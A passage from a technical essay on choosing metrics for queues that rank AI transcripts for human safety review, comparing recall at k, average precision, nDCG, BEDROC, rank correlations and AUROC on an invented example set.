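Here rᵢ is the position of the i-th severe failure in the queue. Ranking B scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/4) / 4 = 1, the maximum. Ranking A scores 0.0025. Random order averages about 0.01 in this set, more than twice the prevalence, because a severe failure that lands near the front by luck raises the score a lot.

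Average precision needs no cutoff, but it needs a line between severe and other failures. It counts an extreme failure the same as a serious one and gives no credit for moderate ones. It also applies a fixed, steep discount for lower ranks. If a queue has a single severe failure, the score is 1 when that failure comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, a difference that would matter little to a team with time for 50 reviews. Scores also vary widely between searches. Stanford NLP gives 0.1 to 0.7 as a normal range for one search system, and notes that scores usually vary less between systems on the same search than between searches on the same system.

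Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, can use harm weights directly. Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced it to reward search engines for putting highly relevant documents ahead of marginal ones. Each item has a gain g, for which a safety team can use its harm weight. We divide each gain by a number that grows with the item's position, add up the results, and compare the total with that of a perfect order:

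DCG at k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to k

nDCG at k = DCG at k ÷ DCG at k for a perfect order

In ranking B, the severe failures contribute 1,000/1 + 100/1.58 + 100/2 + 100/2.32, or about 1,156, and the other 46 transcripts add about 2.5. A perfect order would total 1,207, so ranking B scores 0.96. Ranking A scores 0.06, and random order averages 0.02.

This discount grows slowly. In Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original formula, which divides by the logarithm of the position itself, a document at position 1,024 keeps a tenth of its value. This can distort the score when a few failures account for most of the harm. If we calculate nDCG over all 1,000 transcripts instead of the first 50, ranking A's score triples to 0.17, and most of that score comes from the four severe failures at the back of the queue, which nobody reads. A safety team that uses nDCG should calculate it only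 over the number of transcripts it can review.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of discount somewhat arbitrary, and say much the same of the gains. Their results show that the discount can change which ranking scores higher. They scored five sets of search results with gains of 0, 1, 10 and 100, averaging over the first 200 positions. Set E scored higher than set D without a discount (0.342 to 0.316) but lower with one (0.247 to 0.279). Neither difference was statistically significant with only 20 searches.

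Truchon and Bayly proposed a measure for drug screening with an adjustable discount. They called it BEDROC, short for "Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of receiver operating characteristic". Each severe failure at position r gets a weight that falls exponentially, and we rescale the sum of those weights, W, to run from 0 to 1:

W = Σ e^(−αr/N)

BEDROC = (W − worst W) / (best W − worst W)

α controls how fast the weight falls. Truchon and Bayly suggested 20, which halves the weight about every 35 positions in a queue of 1,000. At that value, ranking A scores 0, ranking B scores 1 and random order averages 0.05.

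The next table shows how the discounted measures change as the four severe failures move back through the queue. The extreme failure is always ranked first among the four, and all other transcripts are in random order. The first row is ranking B.

| Positions of the severe failures | Recall at 50 | Average precision | nDCG at 50 | BEDROC (α = 20) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |
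| 47 to 50 | 100% | 0.051 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 51 to 54 | 0% | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
| 997 to 1,000 | 0% | 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0 |

If reviewers read only the first 50 items, they miss the severe failures when these move from positions 47–50 to 51–54, yet average precision and BEDROC barely change. Both metrics fall much more when the failures move from the front of the queue to positions 47–50, where reviewers still read them, but later. nDCG at 50 falls sharply in both cases because it gives less credit for lower positions and none past position 50. Like recall at 50, it therefore ignores the order of items after the cutoff.

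A team could make BEDROC fit its review capacity better by raising α. At α = 60, about 95% of the weight lies in the first 50 of 1,000 positions, and severe failures at positions 51 to 54 score 0.05 instead of 0.37. But Zhao and colleagues found that when a measure puts too much emphasis on the earliest positions, it becomes worse at distinguishing a good ranking from a lucky one. They call this a "seesaw effect".

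Random rankings can already get misleadingly high BEDROC scores by luck at α = 20. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, 5% of random rankings scored above 0.20 when five of 1,000 molecules were active, and 5% scored above 0.14 when 20 were active. The researchers therefore advise against comparing BEDROC scores from different lists or with different values of α.

### Capture in an AI review queue

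Cenacchi and colleagues' ranking of brittle predictions shows how capture works as a measure of an AI review queue. They tested the ranking on seven public data sets covering subjects such as credit and electricity. They counted a prediction as brittle if a model made it with at least 90% confidence but changed it, or nearly did, when some of the evidence was missing.

Their program scores a prediction by replacing groups of inputs with neutral values, starting with the group whose replacement weakens the prediction most. It records how many groups it must replace before the prediction changes, how quickly the model's support for its answer shrinks, and the smallest partial replacement that changes the answer. The priority score weights these three measures equally.

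Cenacchi and colleagues decided which predictions were brittle using tests that had not produced the ranking, such as random masking and added noise. A score would look excellent if the same test produced both the ranking and the correct answers. They report Capture at q%, the share of all brittle predictions that appear in the first q% of the queue, which is recall at k with k as a percentage.

| Share of queue reviewed | Random order | Best confidence-based score | Fragility score | Lift of fragility score |
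|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 5% | 14.6% | 54.7% | 10.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 23.8% | 73.1% | 7.3 |
| 20% | 20% | 37.4% | 91.4% | 4.6 |

The 91.4% comes from the study's results table, while its abstract gives 88.9%. With either figure, the fragility score's advantage is greatest when people can review only a small share of the predictions. The score's lift falls as that share grows, but so does the highest possible lift. If all the brittle predictions would fit within the share reviewed, the highest possible lift is 20 when people review 5% of predictions, 10 when they review 10%, and 5 when they review 20%.

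Another ranking in the study, based on the model's stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.434, which is worse than chance. Yet its top 5% contained 11.2% of the brittle cases, more than twice what random selection would give. Some of this discrepancy may come from a difference in samples, since Cenacchi and colleagues measured capture only among high-confidence predictions. Still, a team that rejected the ranking because of its AUROC would have missed that its top 5% did better than random.

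The results come from simulated losses of evidence, not real incidents. In a more natural test, which used fields that were actually missing or unavailable in the data, the fragility score's AUROC fell from 0.915 to 0.827, though it still beat every alternative. Capture here also counts every brittle prediction equally, so it doesn't measure how much harm was in the 8.6% that the first fifth of the queue missed, which a safety team would want to know.

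### When some items take longer to read

Setting k as a number of items assumes that all items take about the same time to read. A chat may be a few lines long, while an agent's log can run to hundreds of pages. Source files also vary in length, so software engineers often set the review budget in lines of code. Recall at 20% effort, for example, is the share of defective files that inspectors find by reading 20% of all the lines.

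The best order under such a budget puts the files with the most defects per line first. A method can estimate defects per line by dividing a file's probability of being defective by its length. Guo and colleagues found that this division can magnify small errors. Raising a file's predicted chance of a defect from 1% to 2% barely changes the prediction but doubles the file's score. In their example, this one change moved a defective file behind a large harmless one and cut recall at 20% effort from 100% to 67%.

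They compress the probabilities into a range from 5% to 100% before dividing. In tests on 72 data sets with 16 kinds of model, this gave the best overall results on recall at 20% effort and Popt. The problem is likely to be worse in a safety queue, where severe failures are so rare that most predicted probabilities will be close to zero.

Reading the shortest items first can score surprisingly well because inspectors get through so many of them. *Revisiting Heterogeneous Defect Prediction* (2019) therefore also reports the share of files opened. In its example, inspectors spend 20% of the total effort on 600 of 2,000 files and find 10 of the 40 defective ones. A random selection of 600 files would contain 12 defective ones on average, so the inspectors did worse than random selection even though they found 25% of the defects with 20% of the effort.

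Opening many harmless files also frustrates reviewers. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (2020) counts "initial false alarms", the harmless items that inspectors see before the first real defect, because developers, according to earlier research, ignore tools that raise too many. Ranking B has none. Ranking A has 996 if only severe failures count as defects, but none if moderate failures count too.

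The definition of effort can also change the result. *Critical Considerations on Effort-aware Software Defect Prediction Metrics* (2025) argues that measures based on different definitions of effort, such as code length or complexity, will inevitably give different results. Çarka, Esposito and Falessi (2022) found in *On effort-aware metrics for defect prediction* that, even with the same definition, dividing each file's predicted probability by its size before ranking raised the scores by orders of magnitude. They also found that most studies report only one effort-aware measure, so readers often can't tell how much the choice of measure mattered.

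*Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* found no stable relationship between the usual performance measures and the savings from predicting software defects. Its explanation is that a few very large files account for most of the cost, and the measures don't allow for this.

One very long transcript could distort a safety queue in the same way. Suppose the extreme transcript in the invented set is an agent log that takes as long to read as 200 ordinary transcripts. Its 1,000 units of harm, divided by 200, give 5 units per ordinary transcript's reading time, compared with 10 for a moderate failure. Ranking by harm per unit of reading time would put the log behind all 16 moderate failures, and a team with time for 50 ordinary transcripts could not finish it wherever it ranked. A better approach would be to have software pick out the suspicious passage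 and count only the time needed to read that.

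## Measuring agreement across the whole ranking

Capture depends on a cutoff, but a rank correlation measures how closely the whole queue matches the order of true severity. When severe failures are rare, the correlation depends almost entirely on how well the queue separates harmless transcripts from minor failures. Rank correlations are still useful for some other questions a safety team has to answer.

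### Counting pairs

Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, use a small example. Six items have the true order 1 to 6, and someone ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, 5. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, calculated on positions instead of raw scores. When neither list has ties, there is a shortcut:

rho = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between item i's positions in the two lists. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 1 − 48/210, or 0.77.

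Kendall's tau compares two lists pair by pair. Six items make 15 pairs, and a pair is concordant if both lists put the same item first and discordant if they don't. This ranking has three discordant pairs (3 before 1, 3 before 2, and 6 before 5) and 12 concordant pairs, so tau is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

Tau is easier to explain than rho. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, imagines two lecturers marking the same exam scripts. If tau between their marks is 0.7, they are 70 percentage points more likely to agree than to disagree about which of two scripts is better. Rho can't be interpreted this way, and it first appealed to people partly because they could work it out without a computer.

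Tau-a and tau-b treat ties differently. Suppose the person ranking the six items ties items 2, 4 and 6, which leaves nine concordant pairs, three discordant and three tied. Tau-a divides by all 15 pairs and gives 0.4, because the items have a true order that a better ranking would match. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists, √(15 × 12), and gives 0.45. Urbano and Marrero recommend tau-a for measuring accuracy against a true order and tau-b for measuring agreement between two people when nobody knows the true order.

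A safety back-test has its ties in the other list. The queue gives every transcript its own position, but 900 of the 1,000 transcripts in the invented set are equally harmless. Urbano and Marrero leave the case of truly equal items for future work, and suggest that a ranking could lose marks for putting one of them first. That would be harsh on a review queue, where something has to come first. Somers' D avoids the problem by leaving those pairs out:

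Somers' D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / pairs of unequal severity

All three pair counts have the same numerator. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) explains that they differ in the denominator, and so in how they treat ties. Somers' D is 1 for a perfect queue, −1 for a completely reversed one, and 0 on average for a random one.

### AUROC counts the same way

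AUROC is also based on counting pairs, but only pairs of one severe and one non-severe item. With S severe failures among N items, there are S × (N − S) such pairs. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) shows that AUROC is the share of these pairs that are concordant, with tied scores counting as half. Somers' D on the same pairs is therefore 2 × AUROC − 1.

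*The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) gives a lending example that pairs each of 95 good borrowers with each of 20 who defaulted, making 1,900 pairs. A credit rating orders 1,192 pairs correctly and 357 incorrectly, and ties 351. Somers' D is (1,192 − 357)/1,900 = 0.44. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (1,192 + 351/2)/1,900 = 0.72.

The AUROC scores of ranking A, which has the four severe failures last, and ranking B, which has them first, depend heavily on which tiers count as the failures to find.

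| Failures to find | Pairs | AUROC of ranking A | AUROC of ranking B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious or worse | 4 × 996 = 3,984 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate or worse | 20 × 980 = 19,600 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minor or worse | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | 0.96 | 0.52 |

With the severity cutoff at "serious", B has a perfect AUROC and A has the worst possible one. If the cutoff moves down one tier, A scores higher than B. So a safety team can learn little from a monitor's AUROC until it knows which cutoff the evaluators used.

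### Why severe failures barely register

Somers' D for the five tiers uses all the pairs of unequal severity at once. If the tiers have sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, adding up to N, the number of such pairs is

U = (N² − Σ nᵢ²) / 2

and the share that compares tier i with tier j is nᵢ × nⱼ / U. In the invented set, U is (1,000,000 − 816,666)/2 = 91,667.

| Comparison | Pairs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless with minor | 900 × 80 = 72,000 | 78.5% |
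| Harmless with moderate | 900 × 16 = 14,400 | 15.7% |
| Minor with moderate | 80 × 16 = 1,280 | 1.4% |
| Severe with non-severe | 4 × 996 = 3,984 | 4.3% |
| Extreme with serious | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.003% |
| All pairs of unequal severity | 91,667 | |

Only 3,987 pairs, or 4.3%, involve any of the four severe failures. The general formula for that share is

[S × (N − S) + Uₛ] / U

where Uₛ is the number of pairs of unequal severity among the severe failures themselves, which is 3 here.

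The formula doesn't use the harm weights. The extreme transcript holds 65% of the harm but appears in only 999 pairs, or 1.1% of the total. Moving it from the front of a perfect queue to the back would lower Somers' D only from 1 to 0.978. Collecting more data wouldn't help, because ten times as many transcripts with the same mix of tiers would have a hundred times as many pairs of every kind, and the share would still be 4.3%.

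*The leap to ordinal* (2022), a study that predicts how well patients recover from brain injuries, describes the same property differently. Its overall score, the c-index, averages the scores for each pair of outcome levels, weighted by how common those levels are. Somers' D is twice the c-index, minus 1.

One response is to give each pair of tiers equal weight. Five tiers make ten such pairs, and ranking B then scores 0.7 and ranking A about −0.3. But the comparison of extreme with serious, which uses three pairs of transcripts, would count as much as the comparison of harmless with minor, which uses 72,000. Moving one transcript in the ranking could therefore change the score a lot.

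### The reversal

Ranking A correctly orders all 87,680 pairs of non-severe transcripts but misorders all 3,984 pairs of a severe and a non-severe transcript. Ignoring the three pairs of severe failures, which are too few to matter, its Somers' D is (87,680 − 3,984)/91,667 = 0.913. Ranking B correctly orders all 3,987 pairs that include a severe failure. It orders the other pairs correctly half the time on average, so they cancel out and its Somers' D is 3,987/91,667 = 0.043.

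| | Random order | Ranking A | Ranking B | Perfect order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Somers' D | 0 | 0.913 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0 | 0.391 | 0.019 | 0.428 |
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0.474 | 0.023 | 0.520 |

Every measure in the table scores A far above B, and B little better than chance. Capture ranks B higher, because reviewers who read 50 transcripts would find about 85% of the harm with B and 12.6% with A.

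The last column shows another trap. A perfect queue has a Spearman's rho of only 0.520, because the 900 harmless transcripts share one average rank in the true order while the queue has to spread them over 900 positions. If t is the number of items in a tier, the highest possible rho for a queue without ties is

√(1 − Σ(t³ − t) / (N³ − N))

Ranking A's 0.474 is 91% of the maximum, though it would look like moderate agreement on a scale that ends at 1. The maximum also depends on the mix of tiers. Five equal tiers of 200 would raise it to 0.98, so a team's rho could improve from one month to the next just because more transcripts contained failures.

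*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) shows that no symmetric measure can give the maximum score to every perfect ranking when the outcomes have ties. Tau and rho are symmetric because they give the same value whichever list comes first. Somers' D, which is not symmetric, divides tau between the queue and the true order by tau between the true order and itself. That divisor is 0.18 in the invented set.

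### Giving more weight to the top

Tau gives no extra weight to the top of a list, so it can hide serious mistakes there. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, give an example from TREC, a regular evaluation of search systems. A scoring method that needs far fewer human judgments produced a ranking that had a tau of 0.733 with the ranking from the full scores. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, which means the method reversed the order of more than half the pairs in that top ten.

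Their alternative, average-precision correlation, goes down the queue and asks of each item what share of the items above it belong there:

τₐₚ = (2 / (n − 1)) × Σ C(i) / (i − 1) − 1, for positions i = 2 to n

C(i) is the number of items above position i that are in the right order relative to the item at i. A mistake near the front lowers the score more because items there have fewer items above them, so each wrong pair is a larger share of the comparisons. In a second example from Yilmaz and colleagues, one method scrambles the first four of eight systems and another scrambles the last four. Tau is 0.64 for both, but the formula gives 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

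This still gives little weight to the four severe failures at the back of ranking A. The metric checks whether the items above each item belong there and weights every item's result equally, so those four failures contribute only four of the 999 results. Averaged over all possible orders of the tied transcripts, ranking A scores 0.25 and ranking B scores 0.02, while a perfect queue would score 0.27.

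Vigna's weighted tau, from *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, handles ties directly. It gives each item a weight of 1 divided by its position, and each pair the sum of its two items' weights. For safety work, adding the weights is better than multiplying them, because multiplying would give almost no weight to a swap between the first and last items, which is the worst mistake in a review queue.

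Vigna tested the measure on several ways of scoring the importance of Wikipedia's pages. Closeness put obscure villages and lists of members of parliament at the top, while harmonic centrality put the United States, the United Kingdom and World War II there. Plain tau between these two methods was 0.92, the highest for any pair in the test, but weighted tau was 0.28. The results depend heavily on how fast the weights fall. With weights that fell only logarithmically, they were almost the same as plain tau. With weights that fell as the inverse square of the position, the sensible methods all scored 1.00 against each other, because the tail of the ranking no longer affected the score.

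A user of weighted tau also has to choose whether the weights come from positions in the true order or in the queue. With weights from the true order, the severe failures account for 40% of the total weight of unequal pairs, and ranking B scores 0.43 to ranking A's 0.17. With weights from the queue, the severe failures at the back of ranking A have almost no weight, and A scores 0.82 to B's 0.44. Vigna averages the two scores when there is no agreed true order, and the average puts A slightly ahead. A back-test has a true order, so a team using weighted tau should take the weights from that order.

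Rank-biased overlap works differently. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items, such as the first pages of two search engines. At each depth d, it finds the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common, A(d), and then averages those shares with weights that shrink at each step:

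RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

The setting p, called persistence, can be thought of as the chance that a reader goes on to the next item. The reader gets through 10 items on average at p = 0.9 and 50 at p = 0.98.

The choice of p alone determines which of the two rankings scores higher. At p = 0.9, ranking B scores 0.56 and ranking A 0.28, but at p = 0.98, which seems the natural choice for a team that reads 50 transcripts, A scores 0.57 and B 0.27. Ranking A's first 50 items include about 29 of the true top 50, and ranking B's include about six. The overlap score doesn't reflect that B's six include all four severe failures.

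Ties can also inflate this measure. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found ties in 72% of the rankings from six years of a TREC competition. Some software breaks ties by document number, which puts tied documents in the same order in both lists and so creates false agreement. A team that sorted equally severe transcripts by ID would have the same problem. Corsi and Urbano instead average the measure over all the orders the ties allow, and the figures for rankings A and B follow that method.

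Savage scores replace each position i with the sum 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, and the measure is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. In a queue of 1,000, the first position scores 7.5, the second 6.5, the fiftieth 3.0 and the last 0.001. Neighbouring scores differ much more near the front than near the back, but the 96 minor and moderate failures still outweigh the four severe ones.

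| | Ranking A | Ranking B | Perfect order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average-precision correlation | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Weighted tau, average of both sets of weights | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Correlation of Savage scores | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Ranking B's figures are averages because most of its order is random. Perfect order scores below 1 in each row because equally severe transcripts are tied.

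### Weighting by position is not weighting by harm

All of these measures weight an item by its place in a list. Under Vigna's weights, the worst transcript counts twice as much as the second worst, although in the invented set it does ten times as much harm. Its weight would be the same if it did a million times as much. In a month with no severe failures, the heaviest weights would go to moderate ones, so finding a bad answer could raise a ranking's score as much as finding a catastrophe had the month before.

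A pair count can use harm directly if we weight each pair by the difference between the two items' harm weights. A pair with one extreme failure and one harmless item then counts 1,000, while a pair with one minor failure and one harmless item counts 1. With this weighting, the severe failures account for 85% of the total, ranking A scores −0.70, and ranking B scores 0.85. Adding 1 to each score and halving the result gives the rankings' Popt scores, 0.15 and 0.93. Pair counting weighted by harm is the same measure as the rescaled area under the harm capture curve, so it also includes the part of the queue that nobody reads.

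Some general versions of tau separate the two kinds of weight. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describes one by Kumar and Vassilvitskii with three sets of weights, which a user can apply separately or together. A team could use it to weight items by harm without weighting positions.

### Where rank correlation works well

Rank correlation is probably most useful for comparing two raters. Before a team trusts its severity labels, it may want to know whether two reviewers put the same transcripts in the same order. Tau-b suits this comparison well because neither reviewer's order is the true one, reviewers don't stop at position 50, and a disagreement about two mild cases still suggests that the instructions are unclear. The sample should contain plenty of failures at every tier, though, or tau-b will mostly measure whether the reviewers can recognise a harmless transcript.

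Newson extends the exam example to a choice between two lecturers, with a professor's marks as the standard. Suppose tau with the professor is 0.73 for the first lecturer and 0.67 for the second. Half the difference is 0.03, so if ties are rare, the first lecturer is three percentage points more likely than the second to rank a random pair of scripts in the same order as the professor. A team could compare two AI judges against a senior reviewer in the same way.

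Machine translation researchers use the same count to test automatic scoring methods. They measure how often a method puts two translation systems in the same order as human judges do. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows that this "pairwise accuracy" is a rescaled Kendall's tau, with tau equal to twice the accuracy minus 1. The number of systems is small, and people care about the order of all of them.

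Rank correlation can also help when the review capacity is unknown. A company that sells a risk score to many customers can't test it at one cutoff, because one customer may read 20 transcripts a week and another 2,000. Somers' D needs no cutoff, and it is much more informative when calculated separately for each pair of tiers. For ranking A, it would be 1 for harmless against minor and −1 for harmless against extreme. The −1 means that the score ranks every extreme failure below every harmless transcript, a problem that can't be seen in the overall value of 0.913.

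Another use is to check whether a ranking stays the same when the data or the method changes. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Spearman's rho partly as a measure of how stable a model's rankings are under different conditions.

### The OWASP test

Lambros and Wilson (2026) use rank correlation for a question that suits it in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has ordered its Top 10 for applications built on large language models mainly by expert votes. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the Top 10 project, checked 20 candidate risks against 6,639 incidents from public databases. AI models sorted the incidents into categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for the sorters' known errors.

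A better classifier might have produced a different ranking. To test this, one of the researchers labelled 1,200 incidents by hand, and the researchers compared the order of the categories under those labels with their order under the existing classifier. Spearman's rho was 0.918, and it rose to 0.971 after they adjusted the sample's mix of categories to match the full set.

Four other models then labelled the same incidents, but none produced a clearly better order. The best result came from combining models, which raised rho by 0.009 (95% interval −0.032 to +0.050). All four of the study's "frontier models" date from 2024 or 2025, and three had already helped to label the main set of incidents, so the test is weak evidence that the strongest models of late 2026 would do no better. The human labels also came from just one person, whose first judgment, made without seeing the models' answers,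 differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time.

Rho was still a sensible measure for this question. Twenty categories make 190 pairs, and each category appears in 19 of them, so no large group of trivial items can dominate the result. The whole order fed into the final list, so agreement mattered beyond the first few categories. The question was also about order rather than counts. The existing classifier put every incident into a category, including the roughly 38% of hand-labelled incidents that belonged in none, which inflated some counts but hardly changed their order. A team that wanted to know how many incidents of each kind had occurred could not have relied on a high rho.

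The experts and the incident data mostly disagreed, although the 0.918 could be mistaken for a sign that they agreed. Lambros and Wilson measured the agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. It was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Of the 20 risks, experts ranked prompt injection first, but it was twelfth in the incident data. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Misinformation was thirteenth among the experts and second in the incident data. Neither ranking gives a safety team everything it needs. The incident ranking, for example, reflects how often each kind of failure occurs, not how much harm it does.

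Even in this study, a high correlation hid a disagreement about the top risk. The researchers combined the expert and incident rankings in two ways, and Kendall's tau between the results was about 0.87. But one version ranked prompt injection first, while the other ranked the disclosure of sensitive information first. The researchers reported the two risks as tied for first.

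## Choosing the measure for a given queue

The right measure depends mainly on whether the team can add review time when there is more to read, how bad it would be to miss one severe failure, and whether the measure is for running a particular queue or for comparing scoring methods before anyone has decided how to use them.

Two more rankings of the invented set show why the answers matter. Ranking C has the four severe failures at positions 81 to 84. Ranking D has three of them at positions 1 to 3 and the fourth at position 900. In both rankings, the other 996 transcripts are in random order.

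| | Ranking C | Ranking D |
|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Average precision | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Recall at 50 | 0% | 75% |
| Recall at 100 | 100% | 75% |
| Position of the last severe failure | 84 | 900 |

C scores well above D on AUROC, but D leads by even more on average precision. A team that can read 50 transcripts should choose D, because C would show it none of the four severe failures. A team that can read 100 would catch all four with C but only three with D.

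The share of harm caught also depends on which failure is at position 900. Fifty reviews under ranking D catch about 79% of the harm if that failure is one of the serious ones, but about 20% if it is the extreme one. In the second case, a team with time for 100 reviews would do far better with ranking C, which catches 86%. The figures in the table are the same in both cases because they count every severe failure equally.

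### Fixed capacity or a threshold

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, sort measures by the kind of decision that follows. If a fixed budget limits action to k items and k is known, they recommend precision or recall at k. If k is uncertain, they list AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. If there is no shared budget and each item can be judged on its own, they recommend net benefit when the threshold is known, or a measure of the accuracy of the predicted probabilities when it is uncertain.

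A weekly review queue usually has a fixed budget. An alert that pages an engineer whenever a score passes some threshold does not, at least until the engineer stops answering. Net benefit suits the alert because it subtracts the cost of wasted reads from the failures caught:

net benefit = (s − f × p / (1 − p)) / N

Here s is the number of severe failures caught, f is the number of false alarms, N is the number of items, and p is the lowest chance of a severe failure at which a reviewer would still open an item.

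Suppose a team can stop reading wherever it likes. With ranking D, it would read three transcripts and catch three severe failures. With ranking C, it would read 84 and catch all four, but 80 of those reads would be wasted. C is therefore better than D if catching the fourth failure is worth more than 80 wasted reads. Most safety teams would probably accept that many to catch an extreme failure, but a team that can read only 50 transcripts doesn't have that option.

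A threshold also requires scores that are accurate probabilities. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk predicted by an ovarian tumour model by 100 would not change the model's AUROC or precision-recall area. Doctors who reserved the more extensive surgery for risks above 10% would then withhold it from every woman with cancer. The same error would do no harm in a queue with fixed capacity, because the top 50 items would stay the same.

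### The dispute over AUROC and the precision-recall area

The usual advice is to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to AUROC when failures are rare. The curve plots precision against recall as k grows, and average precision is a common estimate of the area under it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that AUROC depends on the false-positive rate. That rate divides false alarms by the number of harmless cases, so it can be low even when there are a huge number of false alarms.

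Ranking C has a high AUROC of 0.92 even though its reviewers would read 80 less serious transcripts before reaching the first severe one, because those 80 are only 8% of the 996 less serious transcripts. Its average precision is 0.03. Similarly, Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector of hijacked agents that had a respectable AUROC but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.232 when 2% of sessions were attacks.

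The advice remains common, and *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a way to classify rare cases, repeats it. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and the precision-recall area often ranked the methods differently when the test data were imbalanced. It recommends the precision-recall area as the first choice.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the advice is wrong. Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of the false-positive rate at each severe failure, meaning the share of non-severe items that score higher than it:

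AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (FPR / firing rate)

The firing rate is the share of the whole queue that scores higher than a given severe failure. Both averages are over the severe failures. Dividing by the firing rate gives a false alarm near the front more weight than one further back.

When severe failures are rare, this division can hide large differences in position. The severe failures in ranking C have about 8% of the non-severe items above them, and about 8% of the whole queue. For the failure at position 900 in ranking D, both figures are about 90%. The ratio is close to 1 in both cases, so these failures add almost nothing to the precision-recall area, although a team could reach position 84 with a little overtime and could hardly ever reach position 900.

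The second theorem describes how each measure changes when an improved scoring method swaps a severe failure with the less serious item directly ahead of it. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the swap happens (1/3,984, or 0.00025, in the invented set). The precision-recall area rises more if the swap happens at a higher score. For example, moving the first severe failure from position 2 to position 1 raises average precision by 0.125, while moving ranking D's last severe failure from 900 to 899 raises it by about 0.000001.

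McDermott and colleagues state this second result for every pair of mistakes, which is too strong if average precision stands in for the area. The gain from moving the i-th of S severe failures up one place from position r is

i / (S × r × (r − 1))

so it grows with the number of severe failures already found. If ranking C's last severe failure were at 85 instead of 84, moving it up one place would add more than three times as much as moving the first one from 81 to 80. The general tendency is still clear, since r appears twice in the denominator and i can't exceed four here.

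McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what the model will be used for, whether or not failures are rare. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, for screening in which a missed case would do serious harm, and for sharing scarce help fairly between groups. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false alarms are expensive and fairness is not a concern, as when chemists choose molecules for costly tests.

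They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the usual claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Poor sourcing alone wouldn't show that the claim is wrong, but the theorems also count against it.

In a safety queue, missing an extreme failure is very harmful, which favours AUROC, but reviewers see only the front of the queue, which favours the area under the precision-recall curve. Neither is a good choice when k, the number of items reviewers will read, is known. If k is 50, the most important correction moves a severe failure from position 51 to position 50. This raises recall at 50 by 25 percentage points, but raises AUROC by only 0.00025 and average precision by only 0.0001 if no other severe failure is ahead of it.

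### Later replies

Van Calster and colleagues go further in defending AUROC, writing that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They argue that it measures how well scores separate two groups and isn't meant to reflect how serious different errors are. They object that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation, depends on prevalence, and mixes the quality of a ranking with an unstated view about how serious those errors are. They recommend reporting AUROC with net benefit, a check on the predicted probabilities, and a plot of the scores in each group.

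Using AUROC also involves an implicit assumption about costs. Flores and colleagues describe an older result by the statistician David Hand, which shows that AUROC is an average over thresholds weighted by how often the model produces each score. AUROC can therefore evaluate two scoring methods under different mixtures of costs, even though the team that will use them has only one mixture.

Other papers take a middle position. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), from a competition to detect early cancer of the oesophagus, follows McDermott and colleagues in treating neither AUROC nor the area under the precision-recall curve as better in general, and adds that neither measures the workload from false alarms. *AUC is not the problem*, a reply to critics of AUROC in education research, argues that the problem is relying on any single measure. *Routine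 laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both AUROC and average precision, because a model can rank patients well overall and still have few true cases among its most confident predictions.

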